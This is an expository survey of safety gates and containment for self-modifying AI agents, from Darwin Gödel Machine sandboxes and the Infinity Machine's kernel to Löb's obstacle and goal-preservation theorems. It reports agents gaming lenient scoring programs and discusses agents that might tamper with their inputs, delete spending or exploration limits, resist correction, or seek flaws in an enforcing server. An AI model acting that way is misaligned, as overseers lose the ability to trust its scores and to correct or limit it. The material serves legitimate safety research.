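The argument against classifiers depends mostly on the overlap assumption. By Scrivens's definitions, a ball verifier is itself a gate that decides from one feature, the distance from a safe starting point. The bound doesn't apply to it because no unsafe change lies within the radius, so safe and unsafe changes don't overlap on that feature. The bound wouldn't apply to a classifier that used the same feature either. The theorem therefore separates gates that have a feature which reliably marks a safe region from gates that don't. A proof is a good way to find such a feature, and restricting the permitted changes in advance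 is another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do both by certifying regions of weights.

Scrivens measured the overlap in three simulated robots and found a separation between 0.06 and 0.09, far worse for classifiers than the separation of 1 in the worked example. But those were random changes to parameters, and an agent that edits itself on purpose may propose a different mixture of changes. The theorem also assumes that changes vary continuously, as changes to weights do. Scrivens warns that it may not hold when changes come from a discrete set, as they do when an agent edits its code or prompts.

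### Two tests on language models

Scrivens also tested the ball verifier on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The test changed 147,456 parameters that had been added for fine-tuning. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice what it had been after fine-tuning. The verifier accepted 35.2% of changes, and all 50 changes sampled from inside the ball were safe.

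Scrivens again estimated L, this time from 100 random probes with a fivefold allowance for error, but random probes can easily miss the direction in which the model is most sensitive. Fifty safe samples are also weak evidence for a false acceptance rate of zero. If 5% of the changes inside the ball were unsafe, 50 samples would still all be safe about one time in thirteen. The estimates would have allowed a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the size of the parameters. Only eight of 100 changes sampled outside the ball were unsafe, so most of the changes the verifier rejected were harmless.

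The companion paper repeats the test on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters. Over 200 steps of fine-tuning, the verifier accepted 158 without further checks and sent 42 to a slower test of ten hostile prompts. All 42 passed. When the slower test used 50 prompts instead, it received 49 steps and rejected 20, and the finished model failed it. The finished model should have passed if every accepted step was safe and the system undid every rejected one. Scrivens presents these runs as a check on the mechanism and doesn't claim that the prompts measure safety well.

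### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Developers of working self-editing agents let the agent change a great deal but surround it with something it can't change. Most have not tried to build a gate with a finite risk budget.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) drop the original Gödel machine's proof requirement and instead test each new version on programming tasks. Their system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads the records of its own attempts, proposes one new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

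After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, while the first agent solved 20%. It had given itself better editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing among them. Two of its ancestors had scored worse than their parents, so a gate that accepted only improvements would have rejected them and ended this lineage before it reached the best agent.

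The entrance test for the archive therefore does little for safety, so safety has to come from other measures. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated sandbox with strict time limits and limited network access. They monitored the changes and could use the archive to trace and undo any of them. The language model stayed the same, and the agents couldn't alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. They suggest that future systems might include a part that can't be modified and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

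Several later systems edit more of themselves or make their edits faster. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent rebuilds its tools while it works on a task.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in moving parts of the system from fixed to changeable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a procedure written by the developers turned test results into instructions for the next change. In the new system, DGM-Hyperagents, the agent can rewrite that procedure too. It gave itself a lasting memory and a way to track its performance, and these helped when the researchers moved it from reviewing papers and designing robot rewards to grading mathematics. The language models and the evaluation stayed fixed, and the agent could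 change how parents were chosen only in a preliminary experiment. The researchers again relied on sandboxes and human oversight.

### The Infinity Machine's kernel

*Infinity Machine* separates the two parts most explicitly. The changeable part, called the genome, holds the research agent's prompts, tools, skills and notes, and the procedure for proposing changes. The kernel, which is the core of the agent system, holds the scoring programs, the hidden tests, the archive, the budget and the gate. Whatever would let the agent change its own grade belongs in the kernel, while the genome holds what the agent might have a legitimate reason to change.

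The containment doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation:

- Every agent run gets a fresh container or a similar cloud sandbox, with the network off by default and the main file system read-only.
- The kernel's code, the hidden tests and the passwords are never inside the sandbox. Scoring happens in a separate one, and the kernel keeps its own record of what the agent ran.
- A spending cap, $4 per run by default, ends a run at its next call to the model. The developer added it after one run cost $7.15.
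- Agents can't publish anything. In the fully autonomous mode, the agents that choose a problem and audit its scoring program may use the network to read, and the run ends with a report.

A change to the genome may touch at most 12 files. The new version may score at most 0.03 lower on each of two sets of tasks and cost at most 1.5 times as much to run. As the previous section described, changes that produce suspiciously large gains are held for human review, and the operator can restore any earlier version.

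So far this gate has judged one change that the system wrote for itself, which consisted of four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs. The new version scored 0.944 on the first set of tasks, up from 0.927, and its score on the second set did not change. The gate rejected it because it cost 2.02 times as much. All the discoveries the paper reports came from the original genome, so the containment has yet to hold a version that improved itself.

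### The fixed outer part

| System | What can change | What stays fixed | What a change has to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model, the archive and the choice of parents | It runs and can still edit code |
| DGM-Hyperagents | The agent's code and the procedure for improving it | The language model, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents | No minimum score, but better scorers are likelier to become parents |
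| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, skills, notes and the procedure for improving them | The scoring, the hidden tests, the budget and the gate | Limits on lost performance and added cost |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | The model, its training or its task code | The evaluator, the access to test data and the error budget | Statistical evidence of improvement |

Wu and colleagues state the condition behind the third column most plainly. Their guarantee holds only if no change can bypass or rewrite the checker, and a change to the checker needs a separate argument. This is Schneider's requirement that a program be unable to alter its monitor, applied to a gate.

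Keeping the outer part fixed also preserves its mistakes. In one autonomous run, the Infinity Machine looked for a sorting network (a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 31 numbers in order) with fewer than the record 180 comparisons. The agent that set up the task entered the range of scores backwards, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455 and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. An automatic validation, a hostile audit and an independent check all missed the error. No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, but the system would have recorded one as a failure. Agents also exploited lenient scoring programs four times. One agent, assigned to build the smallest possible network that could add, reduced its parameter count to one by relabelling the other parameters as constants. *Infinity Machine* attributes most of the remaining risk to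 these faults in the surrounding software.

Containment can also change how much risk a gate may take. Scrivens's budget assumes that the system should preferably never accept an unsafe change. If the sandbox keeps a bad version from doing lasting damage and the archive can restore the previous one, an operator might tolerate a thousand such mistakes in a million proposals. With a separation of 1, this would raise the classifier's ceiling from 87 useful changes to about 18,000. This works only for mistakes somebody notices. The Infinity Machine's developer saw no attempt to escape a sandbox or read the hidden tests, but didn't systematically search the records for one.

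## Whether an agent can be relied on to keep its own limits

The self-editing systems in the previous section prevent the agent from changing its scoring and, usually, the rule for accepting changes. Some theoretical designs let the agent rewrite anything, including whatever makes it cautious, so a limit lasts only if each version passes it on to the next. This requires the agent to be able to tell that its successor will keep the limit, and to prefer a successor that does.

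### The Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) describes in *Gödel Machines*. Its initial software consists of an ordinary program that deals with the world and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms, statements that the machine takes as given, about its hardware, its own initial code, its environment and its utility function. A rewrite happens in these steps:

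1. The proof searcher generates a replacement program and tries to prove things about it.
2. It looks for one theorem in particular, which states that switching to the replacement at a certain time gives higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is.
3. If it finds a proof, it checks that there is still time to make the switch at the stated moment.
4. The machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

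If the machine leaves its software as it is, it keeps searching. It therefore makes a rewrite only if it can prove that doing so is better than waiting for whatever it might find later, and Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal. The machine doesn't have to calculate the utility of either choice exactly. In one of his examples, it doubles the speed of a subroutine in its own proof searcher, which over a long lifetime should save far more time than the change takes to install.

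Like any gate that requires proofs, the machine misses improvements it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, since people couldn't do much with an unprovable improvement either. His theorem's assumption that the axioms are consistent is more awkward. Inconsistent axioms can be used to prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite is an improvement. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Schmidhuber can assume consistency from outside, but the machine can't prove it. The machine seems to need a similar guarantee even to justify switching to the faster subroutine, because finding proofs sooner is good only if the rewrites they lead to are good.

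### Löb's theorem

In 1955, Martin Löb proved a theorem that shows how little a proof system can establish about its own reliability. Let T be a consistent proof system that can do arithmetic, and let P be any statement. T proves "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T also proves P.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence, much as the halting proof uses a self-referential program. Suppose T does prove "if T proves P, then P". Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then P". Then:

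1. If T proves L, then T proves "if T proves L, then P", because that is what L states.
2. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because it can check the proof step by step.
3. Putting these together, if T proves L, then T proves P.
4. By the supposition, if T proves P, then P. So if T proves L, then P.
5. The last sentence is L. T can carry out this whole argument, so T has proved L.
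6. T can then prove that it proves L, and from that and L it gets P.

The same reasoning affects systems that nobody designed to modify themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express sentences like L. This happens to the logics of knowledge because they include the rule that whatever an agent knows is true, and Löb's theorem turns that rule into a proof of every statement. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem. Any such logic has to restrict self-referential sentences or weaken one of the rules behind steps 1, 2 and 6.

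### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied the theorem to agents that build successors. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves building agents much like itself, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent must never spend more than $100 and acts only when T proves that the action keeps to this limit. It is to hand over to a faster successor with the same rule and the same T. A successor is hardly worth building if the agent can already work out everything it will do, so the agent can't rely on checking each of the successor's purchases in advance. It needs a general assurance that any action T proves to be within the limit is in fact within it.

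One of those actions is spending $1,000, which breaks the limit. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that spending $1,000 keeps to the limit, then it does" only if T also proves that spending $1,000 keeps to the limit. A reliable T doesn't prove that, because it is false. T therefore can't prove the "if" statement either, so the agent lacks the assurance it needs and must refuse the successor.

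If T is reliable, this successor is exactly as safe as the agent that refused to build it, and an engineer observing the agent could see that. The impossibility proof of Moser and colleagues for outside gates relied on a candidate written to defeat the gate, but this successor is not designed to defeat anything.

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Suppose an engineer builds a stack of five systems. System 1 contains arithmetic and the agent's ordinary axioms, and each higher system adds the axiom that whatever the system below it proves is true. An agent that starts with System 5 can then do this:

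| Version of the agent | Proof system it uses | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System 5 | One that uses System 4 |
| 2 | System 4 | One that uses System 3 |
| 3 | System 3 | One that uses System 2 |
| 4 | System 2 | One that uses System 1 |
| 5 | System 1 | None |

An agent that starts with five levels can rewrite itself four times, and each version can prove less than the one before. Adding levels only delays the point at which it runs out of rewrites. At the rate the self-editing agent Hope changed its own code, the five-level agent would use up its rewrites in about 14 hours. To approve all 1,085 of Hope's changes, it would have to start with 1,086 levels.

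### Replies that keep the proofs

According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen minimum strength.

An agent that can leave a task to an endless sequence of later versions may never complete it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, on any day it likes. Today it reasons that it can leave the job to tomorrow's version, which will either press the button or make sure that a later version does. Every later version reasons the same way, so each has a justification for waiting and none ever presses the button. Fallenstein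 and Soares show that simple approaches to the obstacle can lead an agent into this mistake.

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) reports a more positive result, that certain proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove some basic properties of their environment. Soares shows that environments with a particular causal structure meet this condition. The condition limits the result, since an agent in the real world may not be able to prove much about its environment.

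Another solution is to require a different proof. Milawa, a theorem prover that extends its own checker, proves only that everything a new checker accepts also has a proof in the original system, not that it is true. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the claim relates one kind of proof to another rather than proof to truth. Similarly, the agent with the $100 limit could require only that its successor never act without a proof in T. T can often establish this from the successor's code, without using up a level of the stack. But the agent then never establishes that its successor will keep the limit. Somebody else has to judge whether T is reliable, and every later version must still rely on T. For containment this seems a good trade-off, since the people responsible would want to make that judgement anyway.

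Limiting the length of proofs, as agents with limited time and memory must, does not by itself remove the obstacle either. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem that applies to such agents. Critch is interested in a case where the theorem is useful, because it lets programs that can prove things about each other cooperate in games where they would otherwise have a reason to cheat.

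For any fixed length, a system T can in principle show that its own proofs are reliable by checking every text up to that length. If one of them is a proof of P, T can prove P directly. If none is, the search shows that "T proves P within this length" is false. Either way, the agent can conclude that if T proves P within this length, P is true. With 30 symbols, however, there are more than 10<sup>147</sup> texts of 100 characters to check, and the result doesn't cover longer proofs.

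### Replies that use probabilities

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises the broader objection that AI's recent successes came from a shift from logic to statistical learning. This has become more true since. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that working self-improving systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical approximations and benchmarks. So the obstacle doesn't stop any agent now in use. It matters to someone who wants a guarantee, and it leaves open whether agents that reason with probabilities could have one.

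*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Armstrong did not show that a probabilistic agent would accept its successors.

An agent that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities can still run into paradox. Let G be the statement "this agent gives G a probability below one half". If the agent gives G a probability of 0.4 and knows that it does, then it knows G is true and should have given it 1. If it gives G 0.6, it knows G is false and should have given it 0. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász drafted a scheme, known as probabilistic reflection, that avoids the paradox by letting the agent know its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but never exactly. The agent gives G exactly one half and can't tell whether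 the figure is slightly above or below one half. Demski and colleagues note that the scheme is not computationally feasible, which is a more serious limitation than the lost precision.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before there has been time to settle them. If the probabilities are treated as prices for bets, the requirement is roughly that no bettor with a reasonably simple and fast strategy can make unlimited money from them. This allows for an agent that makes mistakes and corrects them as it computes, and the framework handles self-reference well. But it gives no assurance about the agent's early beliefs, which "can be almost anything", as Demski and colleagues put it. It is therefore not much help with a limit that has to hold from the first time the agent modifies itself.

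Demski and colleagues sketch some theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. They use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes whatever action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy, meaning its response to every possible situation, at once. If outcomes depend only on how the agent behaves and not on how it arrives at its behaviour, a policy that produces the same behaviour without self-modification can achieve anything that self-modification could. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

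They find this unsatisfying because such an agent has already decided everything, so there is no later version for it to trust. An agent that decides one step at a time is more realistic but can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes it probably pressed red the other time, it will press red this time too. It might do better to rewrite itself as an agent that plans both choices together.

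They can rule out a preference for self-modification here too, but only under strong assumptions. Each modification can change only one of the agent's responses. The agent must also be able to judge how good a future choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They believe a more realistic theorem should use something like logical induction, but earlier work in that direction by Demski and Martín Soto didn't produce one. Even an agent that doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself may still be indifferent between doing so and not.

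### Which agents keep their goals

An agent that could prove everything about its successor might still prefer one without the limit. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a future version with the same goals will keep working towards them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument and found that it holds only for some designs.

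In this model, the agent chooses at each step an action in the world and the policy or utility function that its next version will use. It can make any modification at any time and knows what the modification does. Each step has a value between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step that came before it. If γ is 0.9, a value of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

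Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that playing properly earns 0.5 per step, and that a version with no interest in chess would earn 0.1. Three designs then value the replacement quite differently:

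| Design | How it judges the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, as if it would go on choosing as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how its next version will choose | 5 | 1.4 |

The realistic agent values changing its goal at 0.5 for the current step plus a total of 0.9 for all later steps, when it would no longer be trying to win, so it keeps its goal. The hedonistic agent replaces its goal at once, and in the worst case then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. The ignorant agent has no preference between keeping and changing its goal, so it may wreck itself by accident.

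Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every version it turns itself into also acts optimally by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so a next version that would choose badly after even one of them has a lower expected value, and an optimal agent won't choose it. They concede that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology. The result is still useful because it holds for every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties, whereas an earlier proof by Bill Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified.

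The theorem shows that the agent won't change its utility function, but not that it will leave the function's inputs alone. For example, a realistic chess agent won't redefine winning, but the theorem doesn't rule out that it will alter the chessboard program so that it appears to have won.

An agent that preserves its goal also preserves any mistakes in it. Everitt and colleagues expect the agent to resist if its designers try to correct those mistakes. An agent whose goal is supposed to develop as it learns may modify itself to stop learning. If the designers make an agent explore, by trying actions that look inferior in case they turn out well, it may remove this behavior because exploring lowers its expected utility.

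The exploration case is the most relevant to containment because a limit, like exploration, usually lowers expected utility. If the $100 limit is a rule in the agent's code and the utility function counts only completed purchases, a realistic agent has a reason to delete the rule. It will keep the limit only if the limit is part of its goal, and putting it there in exactly the right form is an alignment problem.

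This theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep a short horizon either. The proof requires the agent to give some weight to every future step, but the boxed myopic agent gives none to anything after the current episode. It should therefore be indifferent to a modification that takes effect when the next episode begins, even one that makes it care about all later episodes.

### How small errors grow

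Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent always finds the best action, which no real agent does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but allows four kinds of small error. The agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best, have a slightly wrong goal, have slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future by a slightly wrong factor.

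For each kind they calculate the most value an agent could have lost by a given step, looking forward from that step. If the agent's choices can fall short of the best by ε, the worst loss at step *t* is

ε / γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and errors of size 0.01, their formulas give these losses out of a possible 10:

| Source of error | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 67 |
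|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly inferior choices | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.75 | 10 |
| Slightly wrong goal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Wrong discounting behaves like the last two rows, and its effect doesn't get worse with time. An agent with wrong goals or beliefs still chooses perfectly according to those goals and beliefs. It therefore never adopts a version of itself that looks worse to it, so being able to modify itself does no extra harm.

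Inferior choices compound because the agent discounts the future. At the first step, it values a loss of 1.75 at step 50 at only 1.75 × 0.9<sup>49</sup>, or 0.01. An agent that may settle for an option 0.01 short of the best may therefore accept a rewrite that loses it 1.75 at step 50. Its successors can do the same. An agent that discounts the future less deteriorates more slowly. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the loss becomes total at step 918 in the worst case.

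These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do this badly. But after enough steps, one can guarantee nothing about an agent that chooses imperfectly. The figures apply to an agent that can make any modification and that nobody corrects. By the paper's formula, operators who restored the original version every 20 steps would keep the worst loss from inferior choices below 0.08, provided the agent couldn't interfere with the restoration.

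Language-model agents don't closely fit any of these models. They do make imperfect choices, but they don't maximise a written utility function, and nobody can tell from their weights which of Everitt and colleagues' designs they resemble.

### Limits the agent cannot rewrite

Suppose a payment server enforces the $100 limit and the agent has no access to the server's code. The limit then holds for every version of the agent, regardless of what the agent can prove about its successors or which successors it prefers. Engineers can verify the server with any proof system they trust. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the server only compares a number with 100 and does no reasoning about proofs.

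*Paradoxes of rational agency* comes close to this arrangement through logic, suggesting that one response to the obstacle could be to restrict which parts of its source code the machine may rewrite. If the agent's own code enforces that restriction, the agent has the same trouble as before in showing that its successors will respect it, a problem that doesn't arise if the kernel enforces it.

The results about goals still matter to the server's operators because they indicate what the agent might try. If an agent keeps its goals and the limit obstructs them, it has a lasting reason to look for a flaw in the server or persuade someone to raise the limit. If those goals are wrong, it also has a reason to resist correction, so the operators need a stop command that works without its consent.
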